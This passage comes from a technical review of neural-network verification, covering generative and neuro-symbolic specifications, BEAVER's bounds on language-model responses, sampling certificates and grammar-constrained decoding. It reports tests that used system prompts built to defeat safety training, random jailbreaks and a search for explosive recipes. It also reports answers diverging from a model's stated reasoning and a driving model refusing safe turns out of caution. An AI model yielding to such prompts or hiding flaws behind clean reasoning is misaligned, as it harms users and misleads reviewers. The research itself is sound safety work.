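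Segments worked much better. Hanspal and Lomuscio ran the same 100 queries with several specifications on a classifier that labels faces as male or female. The older method runs a decoder and then the whole classifier. With the most detailed decoder, the verifier proved none of the queries, found counterexamples to 42, and left 58 undecided after about 800 seconds each. With the invertible layers, it settled all 100, and successful proofs took between 0.4 and 2.7 seconds on average.

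The verification results changed along with the speed. For the same classifier and face pairs, 39 of the 100 queries had counterexamples with a small decoder, but only 1 to 12 did with the invertible layers, depending on where the researchers cut the classifier. A buyer therefore needs the specification to interpret a claim that this classifier is robust for 99 percent of the pairs.

The check may also lack independence, because the network being checked helps define its own test inputs. Hanspal and Lomuscio reply that one can regard the front of the classifier and the extra layers as another encoder. If two images produce identical values at the cut, the classifier must give them the same answer, so a proof of unchanged answers misses nothing there. This is correct, but a test of stability won't reveal an answer that is stable and wrong. For example, the front of a pedestrian detector might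 produce the same values for a person in dark clothes at night as for an empty road, and the detector would then miss the person consistently.

### Restricting a proof to likely inputs

An attempt to prove a property for every possible input can fail because of images that no camera would take. A proof about small changes to known images is too narrow, because it covers only the neighbourhood of a particular dataset. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes the inputs that a network will encounter as crucial to most attempts to specify correctness. GANs can restrict a proof to plausible images, but their latent variables don't show how likely each image is, and a latent value in the middle of the range may produce a strange picture.

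Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2026), in *VeriFlow*, solve this with a flow, a generative model F that is invertible, so that each image x comes from exactly one z. The probability density of an image is then:

density of x = density of z × (how much F compresses space at z)

In general, the second factor varies. F may spread one part of the latent space over a wide range of images, so a likely z can produce an unlikely x. VeriFlow uses only layers for which this factor is the same everywhere. Multiplying likelihoods by a constant doesn't change their order, so the most likely values of z produce the most likely images.

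The latent density also falls steadily with distance from zero, measured as the sum of the absolute values of the latent variables. The most likely 95 percent of images are therefore those whose z lies within a certain distance r of zero. Linear inequalities can express this condition exactly, and they can also express the layers of the flow exactly once the verifier splits them into cases. An engineer can ask for a proof about the 95 or 99 percent of images that are most likely according to the flow.

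Abu Zaid and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained a flow on zeros and asked whether a small classifier gave the same answer for each likely zero and every image very close to it. One such proof took 3.7 seconds. Checking images one at a time would cover only about 160 or 170 images in that time, depending on the verifier, and the MNIST test set has about a thousand zeros.

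The experiment tested the idea only weakly. The verifier behaved erratically with two networks in one query, so the researchers replaced the intended region with a small box containing less than 1 percent of it, which makes the comparison of running times optimistic. They also tested the flow itself and found that its regions contained about the right share of real digits, but probably some unrealistic images too. The unrealistic images are fairly harmless, since they make a proof harder to obtain but a proof that covers them still covers the real ones.

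The choice of 99 percent needs more care. Girard-Satabin and colleagues mention a fatal crash in which a car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. Such scenes are rare, so a flow trained on ordinary traffic might well place this one in the remaining 1 percent, which the proof would not cover.

### Neural networks inside logical formulas

A learned model can also enter a specification without generating anything. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, consider a network f that chooses a car's next action from a camera image, and the rule that the car must slow down at a stop sign. Instead of defining stop signs in pixels, they train a second network g to detect them and write:

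if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate", for every image x

Here g is a predicate, a part of the formula that is true or false for each image. Xie and colleagues call it a specification network. A formula in their language, NESAL, sets one condition on the inputs and another on the outputs, and can include any number of these networks. To check the rule, a program translates both networks into equations and uses a solver to search for an image with g(x) = "yes" and f(x) ≠ "decelerate". If no such image exists, the rule holds.

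The same language can restrict a proof to familiar inputs. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, usually badly if the image is unlike those it trained on. If h is an autoencoder and d measures the difference between two images, the formula reads:

if d(x, h(x)) ≤ ε, then f satisfies the requirement on x

Xie and colleagues compared counterexamples with and without this condition on MNIST. Counterexamples generated without it were often random noise, and none looked close to a real digit. The examples they show with the condition resemble digits, which makes them far more useful for repairing the classifier.

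The researchers ran 2,200 checks on tiny networks, which had one to three hidden layers and took images of at most 28 by 28 pixels. The verifier proved that the traffic-sign classifiers agreed with the specification networks for individual signs. It found counterexamples in all the other checks except one, which ran out of time. The counterexamples are not surprising, because the researchers had not trained the networks to satisfy any of the formulas. The formula also covers every possible grid of pixels, including noise that g happens to label as a sign, and f fails the check if it disagrees with g about that noise.

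The "if" in the formula creates the opposite danger. If g never outputs "yes", the rule is true of every image, and the solver will certify a car that never brakes. More realistically, if g fails to detect stop signs covered in snow, the rule doesn't require the car to brake for them. A less capable specification network can therefore make the proof easier.

Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two don't make the same mistakes. They also suggest that regulators, or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV, could supply specification networks. A carmaker would then have less opportunity to choose a convenient one.

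For several years, the standard tools made such formulas awkward to use. Xie and colleagues had to modify the verifier Marabou because it could not handle two networks in one query. When Abu Zaid and colleagues ran their experiments, another leading verifier still could not express their combined property. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) defines a common language for verification queries that lets a single query declare several networks. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), entrants handled most of the benchmarks written in this language and used the older version when they encountered unfamiliar constructs.

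A common language does not make the queries easier to solve. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) argues that methods like Xie and colleagues' cannot scale to large networks because they depend on constraint solvers. Its method instead computes bounds and applies to systems that combine a network with probabilistic logical reasoning.

### The generator's blind spots

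The main objection to all these methods is that the proof doesn't cover anything the learned specification leaves out. Suppose the carmaker's generator never learned to draw people in wheelchairs. The verifier can prove that f recognises every pedestrian g produces, but the car may still fail to brake for a wheelchair user. Hanspal and Lomuscio describe a subtler form of the problem. If a decoder draws the same picture whatever the value of some attribute, a verifier may wrongly suggest that the attribute doesn't affect the classifier, when the attribute never varied in the pictures the classifier was given.

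For example, one of the simplified generators that Katz and colleagues trained drew only the stretches of runway between the painted dashes of the centre line. Training had rewarded it for fooling the discriminator, and a narrow set of convincing images was enough to do that. A proof based on this generator would not have covered images showing the dashes. The researchers noticed the problem and used another generator.

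Defenders reply that engineers can test the generator separately, as Katz and colleagues did. One audited generator could then be used to check many different networks. But missing kinds of image matter more to a safety proof than unrealistic images, so the audit has to look for them. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested realism by showing people pairs of real and generated X-rays and asking which was real. For latent ranges up to 1.0 the answers were close to chance, and for ranges of 4.0 or more people were right over 70 percent of the time. This test shows an auditor where to stop widening the range, but it can't reveal a missing kind of image, since a generator that drew one perfect X-ray over and over might pass.

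Katz and colleagues directly measured the generator's coverage of its training images, which they call recall. For each training image, they used a verifier to find the closest image the generator could produce for the same position and heading, then counted how many training images had a match within a chosen distance.

Some such tolerance is unavoidable. Four numbers determine each image from the runway generator, while a real image has 128 pixel values that can vary separately, so hardly any real image matches a generated one exactly. The proof is relevant to real images only if the controller also behaves well on images near the generated ones. Suppose engineers could prove that it makes no error on any image within a distance r of a suitable generated image. Then for a real image x:

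P(error on x) ≤ P(no suitable generated image lies within r of x)

Katz and colleagues left proofs that combine generated variation with pixel noise to future work, but one minus their recall estimates the right-hand side, the share of real images with no generated match within r. Estimating that share for images outside the training set would require new photographs. If engineers took 300 at random and every one had a match, they could say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 1 percent of similar scenes lack a match. The overall guarantee would be statistical, even though one step is an exact proof.

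Pixel distance also poorly reflects which differences between images matter. Changing one pixel from white to black counts as a distance of one, and in an 8 by 16 pixel image, a person far down the runway might occupy only one pixel. A photograph with that person would then be close to a generated image of an empty runway, so the recall score would barely drop if the generator never drew people.

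New photographs help only if they come from the conditions in which the system will operate. Katz and colleagues took their training images from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway and left other weather and times of day to future work. Their generator could match every new image from that stretch without ever producing an image of a runway in the rain.

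## Proving bounds on a language model's responses

The verifiers for image networks worked through a network layer by layer, which is impractical for a language model with billions of parameters. However, a language model outputs the probability of every possible next token each time it runs, and BEAVER, a verifier built by Wadhwa and colleagues, needs only those probabilities from the model. It takes a language model, one prompt and an oracle (a fixed yes-or-no test of a complete response), and computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model's response passes the test.

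For a prompt x, that probability is a sum:

P(x) = sum of p(y | x) over all complete responses y that the oracle accepts

P(x) equals 1 − p(F | x), where F is again the set of forbidden responses, so a lower bound on P(x) also gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation. There are too many responses to compute the sum exactly. Most of them have almost no probability, so BEAVER checks the likely ones and tracks the total probability of those it has not yet checked.

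### Growing a tree of responses

BEAVER stores responses as a tree, with the empty response at the root. To extend a partial response, it runs the model once on the prompt and the text so far (a forward pass), then adds a branch for every possible next token. The number of forward passes is the main measure of the computation required. An end-of-text token completes the response. The probability of any text is the product of the token probabilities along its path from the root.

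The ends of all the branches form the frontier. Each is a response the oracle has accepted, a response it has rejected, or an unresolved text, which may be unfinished or just not judged yet. Their probabilities always add up to 1, which gives the bounds:

lower bound = total probability of the accepted responses

upper bound = 1 − total probability of the rejected responses

Treating every unresolved text as violating the constraint gives the lower bound, and treating every one as satisfying it gives the upper bound. Both bounds are therefore sound after every step, so an engineer can stop at any point and keep the result.

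At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable unresolved text. If the text is complete, the oracle checks it. Otherwise, BEAVER extends it. This is branch and bound again, but BEAVER splits the set of possible outputs instead of a network's range of inputs.

### A worked example

Suppose a stranger asks the shop's assistant for Maria Keller's address, and the oracle rejects any response that contains it. To keep the tree small, let each step add a whole phrase instead of a token. The first forward pass assigns probability 0.80 to a complete refusal, 0.05 to a complete leak, and 0.15 to an unfinished response, "I'm not supposed to say, but". The assistant then either completes that response with a refusal (overall probability 0.135) or gives the address (0.015).

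| Step | Bounds on the safe probability |
|---|---|
| Run the model on the prompt | [0, 1] |
| Judge the refusal (0.80) | [0.80, 1] |
| Extend the unfinished response (0.15) | [0.80, 1] |
| Judge the refusal it leads to (0.135) | [0.935, 1] |
| Judge the immediate leak (0.05) | [0.935, 0.95] |
| Judge the remaining leak (0.015) | [0.935, 0.935] |

The bounds change when the oracle returns a verdict. Extending a response only divides the unresolved probability among more branches, so it doesn't change the bounds.

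A safe probability of 0.935 means that if strangers send this exact prompt 1,000 times, the assistant will leak the address 65 times on average. The count varies by chance, but in about 95 percent of such batches it will be between 50 and 80. If the engineer had stopped at the bounds [0.80, 1], the proof would have shown only that the average was at most 200.

### What the optimality theorem says

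Real trees are too large to explore fully, so the user sets a tolerance, such as 0.001, and BEAVER stops once no unresolved text has a probability above it. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other verifier reaches a given tolerance in fewer forward passes, provided it also starts from an empty tree and extends one partial response per pass.

The proof relies on the fact that adding tokens to a partial response can never make it more probable. If a partial response has a probability above the tolerance, so does every shorter beginning of it. To reach the tolerance, any verifier has to extend every partial response whose probability is above it. BEAVER always extends the most probable partial response next, so it extends exactly these.

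The theorem doesn't guarantee tight bounds, because the tolerance applies to each unresolved text separately and many small probabilities can have a large total. In the paper's toy example, a model answers a request with computer commands, and the oracle forbids a few dangerous ones. BEAVER reaches a tolerance of 0.08 after eight forward passes, but the safe probability could still be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.91. The rule also doesn't always narrow the bounds fastest. For example, BEAVER would extend a partial response with probability 0.5 before one with probability 0.3, even if the first might have hundreds of possible endings and the second is a single token from its end.

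A verifier that knows something about the oracle can also go below the theorem's minimum. In the toy example, using a forbidden command is a permanent violation, so BEAVER can reject a response as soon as the command appears. This requires three fewer forward passes and lowers the upper bound to 0.83.

Models now have vocabularies of around 150,000 tokens, so BEAVER cannot keep every branch. In the experiments, it kept at most the 500 most likely tokens at each step and dropped the least likely partial responses when the frontier grew beyond 10,000. It counts everything it discards as unresolved, so the bounds remain sound. However, the gap between them is always at least the discarded probability, which averaged 2.4 percent on the code-writing task.

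### Experiments on five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five publicly downloadable models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. In the privacy task, the prompt lists five people with their email addresses and asks for a sixth person's address. In the code task, the model continues a C or C++ file that breaks off just before a line known to be insecure. In the toxicity task, the model completes a sentence chosen to provoke abusive language. The researchers capped responses at 16 tokens for the privacy task and 32 for the others.

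The experiment with BEAVER used 300 prompts per task, each with a system prompt designed to overcome the model's safety training. One system prompt, for example, describes the model as part of an automated pipeline for repairing corrupted records. A prompt counts as risky if BEAVER proves that the probability of a safe response is below 0.9, and as safe if it proves that the probability is at least 0.9. If BEAVER proves neither, the prompt remains unclassified.

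| Model | Privacy: risky / safe / open | Code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

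"Safe" is a generous label here. The shop's assistant, which leaks an address 65 times in 1,000, would earn it.

A model's safety on one task is a poor guide to its safety on others. Qwen3-4B was risky on far fewer toxicity prompts than Gemma-3-12B, but the two were close on code. The bounds were tightest for privacy, where an answer is an email address and only a few addresses are likely. For Qwen3-4B, the average lower and upper bounds on the probability of a safe response were 0.513 and 0.517 on privacy, but 0.684 and 0.908 on toxicity.

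On average, a privacy prompt took 19 forward passes and 3.5 seconds, a code prompt took about 1,140 passes and 133 seconds, and a toxicity prompt took about 540 passes and 123 seconds, mostly spent running the toxicity classifier. With 32 prompts running at once, a set of 300 took less than 25 minutes on one graphics processor (two for the largest model). A smaller tolerance settles more prompts but takes many more forward passes. For Qwen3-4B on code, lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the number of unsettled prompts from 176 to 99 but raised the average number of passes from 219 to 6,126. The tree also grows very quickly as responses get longer.

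The researchers compared BEAVER with a "sampling verifier", which draws complete responses at random and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones it finds. The sampling verifier's bounds are also sound, since chance affects only which responses it finds. On toxicity, the number of prompts certified as risky was 7.6 times as high with BEAVER, which used less than a quarter of the forward passes. On code, it was 1.2 times as high. On privacy, the verdicts were almost the same, but the sampling verifier needed 13 times as many passes because it kept drawing the same few addresses.

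This comparison makes sampling look weaker than it is. On the toxicity prompts, at least 68 percent of Gemma-3-12B's probability went to toxic responses on average, and BEAVER used about 595 forward passes per prompt. The same number of passes would generate eighteen complete responses. If a prompt leads to toxic text 70 percent of the time, about thirteen of the eighteen would be toxic. If the true rate were 10 percent or less, the chance of seeing that many would be below one in a million. A tester who counted the toxic responses would call this prompt risky with very little doubt. The sampling verifier often can't, because it counts each response only as its own tiny probability.

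### Certificates from samples

The tester who counts is using a statistical certificate, a bound inferred from random samples that holds with a stated confidence. The simplest case is a clean test. Suppose the shop draws 300 independent responses to a prompt and none leaks an address. If the true leak rate is q, the probability of this result is (1 − q)³⁰⁰. At a rate of 1 percent, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. Any higher rate would give a clean test less than 5 percent of the time. The exact limit is:

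1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The shop can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the leak rate is below about 1 percent. The confidence level describes the method, so if testers use it repeatedly, at most 5 percent of their limits will be too low, though they can't tell which ones from the samples alone.

Clopper–Pearson intervals, published in 1934, extend this reasoning to any number of failures and give both an upper and a lower limit on the failure rate. The upper limit is the rate at which the probability of seeing that few failures or fewer is 2.5 percent, and the lower limit is the rate at which the probability of seeing that many or more is 2.5 percent. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses these intervals. Because the 5 percent risk of error is split between the two limits, the upper limit is 1.2 percent when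 there are no failures in 300 samples.

At 95 percent confidence, the number of clean samples required is roughly three divided by the rate, so the shop's limit of one leak in a million would take about three million responses. BEAVER's proofs did not come close to such a limit in these experiments. Its narrowest average interval, for Qwen3-4B on privacy, was 0.004 wide.

Sampling applies more widely than BEAVER, which needs the model's next-token probabilities. Companies with closed models may not share these, but a sampling test needs only responses, which can be long and can come from a complete product. *C-SafeGen* (2026), for example, gives a high-confidence upper bound on the risk of a model running with its guardrails. It can also certify a set of configurations while limiting the chance that any of the certificates is false. Without such a correction, a company that tested twenty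 configurations independently at 95 percent confidence could have a 64 percent chance that at least one bound was wrong.

### From one prompt to many

A bound proved for one prompt applies only to that prompt. To cover more, testers define a probability distribution over prompts, sample from it and infer the failure rate for the rest. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 300 prompts per task this way, from sets of 4,096 to 10,000 combinations of a request and a hostile system prompt. BEAVER proves its result for each sampled prompt, and a Clopper–Pearson interval then bounds the share of all combinations that BEAVER would certify as risky.

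With 95 percent confidence, at least 42 percent of the privacy combinations are risky for each model. The figures range from 27 to 46 percent on code, and from 14 percent for Qwen3-4B to 90 percent for Gemma-3-12B on toxicity. The paper's results support the 42 percent figure only for privacy, although its introduction gives it for all the tasks. These figures are for prompts built to defeat the model's safety training, so they don't predict what ordinary customers would see.

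The researchers count open prompts as not risky, so only the lower end of each interval is a valid bound on the true share of risky prompts. For example, Qwen3-4B's interval on code runs from 29 to 40 percent, but 143 of its 300 prompts were open. If most of those were risky, the true share would be far above 40 percent.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for defining such distributions. A Lumos program starts from a graph of linked facts or questions, picks part of it at random, turns that part into a prompt and passes the model's response to a judge. The language ensures that the samples are independent, which the statistics require.

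They rewrote two of Chaudhary's earlier certificates as Lumos programs. The first checks for bias by having the model complete the same sentence about a male and a female engineer, each preceded by the same randomly assembled jailbreak. A classifier then judges whether the two answers differ in meaning. The second tests medical knowledge using a graph of over 100,000 items. The program might choose a random drug, one disease it treats and another for which it is dangerous, then ask the model to identify the drug. The correct answer comes from the graph, so simple text matching can check the model's answer.

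Another program samples whole conversations as paths through a graph of related harmful questions, and a conversation fails if any reply in it is harmful. The shop could adapt this to detect cases where the stranger gets Maria's address in two steps, since a sampling test needs only a few hundred conversations.

Chaudhary and colleagues also tested models that answer questions about images from a driving simulator. They asked Qwen2-VL "Is a right turn possible?" in 200 scenes where the road was clear, so the correct answer was always yes. The 95 percent interval for correct answers was 78 to 88 percent in good weather and 3 to 10 percent in heavy rain. In the example they show, the model advised against turning because of poor visibility. They call this a critical safety failure, but excessive caution is not the most dangerous kind of error. Another model, Llava, gave the right answer about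 braking in only 19 to 30 percent of clear-weather scenes, and in one of them it called the road clear when a barrier stood directly ahead. The certificates do not distinguish excessive caution from missed hazards.

An average failure rate can hide how failures are distributed across prompts. A rate of 1 percent could mean that every prompt fails once in a hundred attempts, or that one prompt in a hundred fails every time. The difference matters a great deal if someone is searching for a prompt that makes the model fail. BEAVER's bounds for each prompt can distinguish the two cases.

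For a single prompt to an open model, BEAVER's guarantee is stronger than a statistical one because it involves no confidence level. Chaudhary and colleagues, who use BEAVER in one of their experiments, argue that statistical certification gives the strongest guarantees attainable for real deployments. Their claim is reasonable for closed models.

### Searching for rare harms

Sampling is least useful for responses that almost never occur. Nazeri and colleagues search for such responses in the same kind of tree, but their method gives only a lower bound on the probability of harm. It requires an oracle whose rejections are permanent.

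To guide the search, they collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt from a model without safety restrictions. They average the internal activations that each group produces in the model under test, and the difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with harm. The search favours partial responses that are probable and whose activations point in that direction. This heuristic may work poorly for some models, but the bound is still sound because it adds up only the probabilities of texts that the oracle has rejected.

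One experiment asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive, with an oracle that looked for the names of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the search proved that the probability of a violation was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷ at one setting. A Clopper–Pearson interval with the same budget ran from 0 to 5.2 percent. Together, the results are consistent with a violation rate anywhere from about one in 2.5 million attempts to about one in twenty.

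For a similar question to Microsoft's Phi-4, the lower bound was 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful responses they found that the model "cannot be certified for safety". Whether it can be certified depends on the requirement, since a lower bound of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ is compatible with a limit of one in a million. The harmful responses may be more useful than the bound, since developers can train the model not to produce them.

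Wadhwa and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 prompts per task, with the budget for each prompt set by the number of forward passes BEAVER had used. For Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, BEAVER certified 47 prompts as risky and the method of Nazeri and colleagues certified 20. The latter method can never certify a prompt as safe, because it gives no upper limit on harm. But Wadhwa and colleagues used their own implementation of it and tested whether the violation rate exceeded 10 percent. Nazeri and colleagues were looking for events millions of times rarer, which BEAVER would normally leave unresolved at a tolerance of 0.001.

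### Answers that depart from the reasoning

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reviewers often read this reasoning to judge whether a model is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues checked whether the answers agree with the reasoning. They took ten prompts from each of the toxicity and code tasks and had two reasoning models write 50 chains of reasoning per prompt. For each chain, they used BEAVER to bound the probability of a safe answer.

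On toxicity, the answers mostly agreed with the reasoning. When the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse, BEAVER certified the answer as risky in 6 of 103 cases for the first model and 9 of 301 for the second. On code, even when the draft in the reasoning passed the security check, the final answer was risky in 11 of 49 cases for the first model and 80 of 164 for the second.

The last figure, almost half, includes drafts that passed because they were incomplete. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft stopped before the insecure line, which the answer then added. The figure is therefore not evidence that the model plans safe code and then writes something else, but a reviewer who read only the reasoning would still miss the flaw.

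The refusals also show how tolerance limits a proof of safety. In the 301 chains where the second model decided to refuse, BEAVER could certify only one answer as safe. A refusal can be worded in many ways, and when most of those wordings have a probability below 0.001, BEAVER leaves them unresolved, even if they are harmless.

### Conditions on the guarantee

All these bounds depend on what the oracle counts as a failure. In the privacy task, for example, a response fails if it contains any address on the Enron list, even one that belongs to the wrong person. For toxicity, the researchers had to choose a threshold, the classifier score at which a text counts as toxic. In an earlier test with 318 prompts, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 lowered the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201. The bounds are sound at either threshold, but they apply to different definitions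 of toxic text.

BEAVER treats a response that reaches 32 tokens as complete, so its proof doesn't cover an insult in the thirty-third token. A risky verdict still holds for longer responses, because a response with an insult in its first 32 tokens remains toxic however it continues. A safe verdict covers only the first 32 tokens, and the shop's assistant might well write a polite sentence of that length before it gives away an address.

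Decoding settings can also change the result. The main experiments used the model's raw probabilities, known as temperature 1. Many products use a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier, or exclude unlikely tokens. When Wadhwa and colleagues had Qwen3-4B always choose the most probable token, the number of safe code prompts rose from 53 to 215 and the number of risky ones fell from 103 to 85. No prompts remained open, because each had only one possible response. Verification took about 27 forward passes per prompt instead of 1,134. A company that has chosen its decoding settings should therefore verify the model with them.

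In *Lumos*, Chaudhary and colleagues estimated how often Qwen3-4B keeps email addresses private under random jailbreaks. They used BEAVER to bound the rate for the model's raw distribution, and the average bounds were 52 and 76 percent. When they sampled one response per prompt with the model's default decoding settings, the interval was 94 to 99 percent. Both results could be right because they describe different distributions, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that sampling missed most of the leaks. A customer would get responses generated with whichever settings the shop uses.

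Statistical certificates also require the tested prompts to resemble those the system will receive. The certificates for safety judges in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) hold only if the generating model's parameters, decoding procedure, system prompt and prompt distribution stay the same after certification. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) studies models that answer a question only when their stated confidence passes a threshold, chosen to keep the error rate below 20 percent. When the researchers applied thresholds chosen on one set of questions to another set, the error rate exceeded that limit by up to 30.6 percentage points.

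BEAVER's verdicts can change between identical runs because the server that runs the model returns slightly different probabilities each time. Between two such runs on Qwen3-4B, 3 to 6 of the 300 verdicts per task changed. Each proof applies to the probabilities from one run, so a prompt whose bound is very close to 0.9 may be certified in one run and left undecided in the next.

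## Building constraints into the generation process

BEAVER's bounds can show the shop that its assistant leaks an address 65 times in 1,000, but they don't stop the leaks. The shop could retrain the model and check it again, or it could keep the model and change the sampling procedure so that the assistant cannot produce a forbidden response. In the second case, the proof is about the procedure rather than the model.

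Redrawing every forbidden response, as Vieira and colleagues do, is slow when allowed responses are rare. Other methods constrain the output during generation, or decide beforehand which outputs the system may use. They avoid most of this wasted computation, but they can make the outputs worse or less varied, and each works only for certain kinds of rule.

### Masking tokens that break a grammar

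Constrained decoding enforces a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are allowed. Suppose another program at the shop reads the assistant's answers to delivery questions, and the grammar allows only answers of this form, with one of three status words and any date:

{"status": "sent", "arrives": "2026-10-12"}

Before the model generates each token, a parser works out which tokens could still lead to an allowed string. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) defines the result as a token mask, which has a 1 or a 0 for every token in the vocabulary. The sampler sets the probability of every token marked 0 to zero and scales up the rest so they sum to 1. No string in this grammar contains a home address, so the assistant can't reveal one in these answers, whatever a stranger types.

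Prompting and fine-tuning only change how likely each token is, whereas a mask makes some outputs impossible. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) draws this distinction and notes that an exact mask guarantees only that every finished string obeys the grammar. The content may still be wrong, and the model may never finish. For example, the mask ensures that a date follows "arrives", but not that the parcel will come on that date. If the grammar included a free-text field, the model could keep writing in it until it reached the length limit, and the cut-off string would break the grammar.

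Grammars can describe data formats, database queries and much of the syntax of programming languages, including brackets nested to any depth, which finite automata can't track. They can also exclude a fixed list of strings. A single grammar can't apply different rules to different users, but an online shop could switch to a more permissive grammar once a customer has logged in.

Masking is usually fast because engines such as XGrammar do much of the work in advance when the grammar is fixed. However, the way developers write the grammar can greatly affect speed. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) compares two grammars that both allow every string of a's and b's. One adds a letter at a time. The other joins shorter strings, so it can build "aaa" from "a" and "aa" or from "aa" and "a". The two grammars produce identical masks, but for each new letter, an engine that records every possible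 structure does a constant amount of work with the first grammar and work proportional to the square of the string's length with the second.

### How masking distorts the model

Masking also changes the relative probabilities of the strings it allows. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes five binary digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The grammar allows 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. If the sampler drew complete strings and discarded the forbidden ones, each of the 17 allowed strings would have a probability of 1/17. With masking, the first digit is still 0 half the time, and after that 0 the mask allows only more zeros. The string 00000 therefore has a probability of 1/2, and each of the other 16 strings has a probability of 1/32.

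The mask goes wrong because it ignores how likely each choice is to lead to an allowed string. *Attention Meets Reachability* gives the exact correction. Let c(s) be the probability that the unmasked model, continuing from the text s, ends with an allowed string. The correct probability of the token v after s is then:

p(v | s) × c(sv) / c(s)

In the example, c is 17/32 at the start, 1/16 after a first 0 and 1 after a first 1, so the first digit should be 0 with probability ½ × (1/16) / (17/32), which is 1/17. Masking gives the correct probabilities at a step only if c is the same after every token it allows.

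This distortion can cause harm. Suppose the assistant would refuse a stranger's request for someone's home address 80 percent of the time, but a developer imposes a grammar that requires a house number and a street name. The mask removes every refusal, so the assistant has to write an address, which may be the correct one.

Calculating c exactly is impractical because it requires summing the probabilities of all allowed continuations, so Özgü and colleagues estimate it. For each grammar, they draw 1,000 unmasked completions and record which are valid. They then train a small model to predict validity from the candidate token and the parser's current state. The sampler multiplies each allowed token's probability by this prediction. It never restores a token that the mask removed, so the output still obeys the grammar.

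They measured the distortion with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. On average, the correction made the divergence four to five times smaller than with masking alone, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long. Another method, which corrects the distribution by repeated sampling, was up to 20 times slower than masking. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask in place, rewarding good complete outputs.

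A low KL divergence means that the sampler has preserved the original model's relative probabilities, but the answers can still be wrong. If the model usually writes bad database queries, a faithful sampler will produce bad queries with valid syntax.

### Sampling only from proved regions

A drone's flight path is a list of coordinates, and the rules for it concern distances and times. In *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) write such rules in signal temporal logic, which adds numerical conditions and time limits to operators such as "always" and "eventually". For example, a rule might require the drone to always stay more than a set distance from every building during the next 30 steps.

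The generator turns a random latent value z into a path. The drone obeys the rule if z falls in a certain region of latent space, so a sampler that drew only from this region would never produce a bad path. The exact region is usually too complicated to compute. The researchers' method, certified guidance, looks for boxes inside it:

1. Start from a random z and adjust it to raise the path's robustness score, which measures how much the path could change before it broke the rule.
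2. Draw a tiny box around the result and use a neural-network verifier to try to prove that every z in the box gives a path that obeys the rule.
3. Enlarge the box a little at a time until the proof fails or the box meets another one, and keep the largest box that passed.
4. Repeat from other starting points.

To generate a path, the sampler chooses a box with probability proportional to the box's original probability, then draws z from inside it. Within each box, the values of z keep their original relative probabilities.

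Giacomarra and colleagues tried this on four planning tasks. The table shows the share of GAN-generated paths that obeyed the rule. "Guided" paths come from the first step alone, without any proof.

| Task | Rule | Original | Guided | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze | Keep clear of the walls | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Crossroads | Stay on the road and turn left | 27% | 72% | 100% |
| Obstacles | Reach the goal without a collision | 11% | 96% | 100% |
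| City | Fly a drone clear of the buildings | 47% | 99% | 100% |

Most of the original GAN's paths broke the obstacle rule, even though none of its training paths did. Guidance also scored 100 percent in the maze, but that score covers only a sample of paths.

Once the boxes exist, generation is fast. The certified GAN produced 200 valid paths in about half a second. The original GAN took 3 seconds because it had to discard paths that failed, and guidance took 20 minutes because it ran a separate search for every path. Most of the computation happens beforehand. One check of one box took about two minutes, and the method repeats the check each time it enlarges a box. The proof also covers only one starting position, so a drone that takes off from somewhere else needs new boxes.

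To check whether the paths were still typical of the GAN, the researchers calculated how likely the paths' latent values were under the original distribution. In the city task, the average log-likelihood per path was about −43 for the original GAN, −47 for the certified one and −71 with guidance. Guidance had pushed the latent values into regions the GAN would rarely sample, and certification mostly avoided this.

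In the crossroads and obstacle tasks, the certified samples were even likelier than the original GAN's, which may mean they were less varied. The latent values follow a bell curve in many dimensions, where random draws seldom land near the centre, so unusually likely samples are probably clustered there. The method also used at most 20 boxes per task, which left out many safe paths. The published plots show a reasonable range of routes, but the paper doesn't measure diversity.

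Diffusion models were much harder to certify because the verifier has to follow each box through every denoising step. The researchers reduced the process to six steps, removed all randomness after the initial noise, and used shorter paths and easier rules. One check still took about two hours, and they could not certify a diffusion model for the city task.

### Correcting each sampling step

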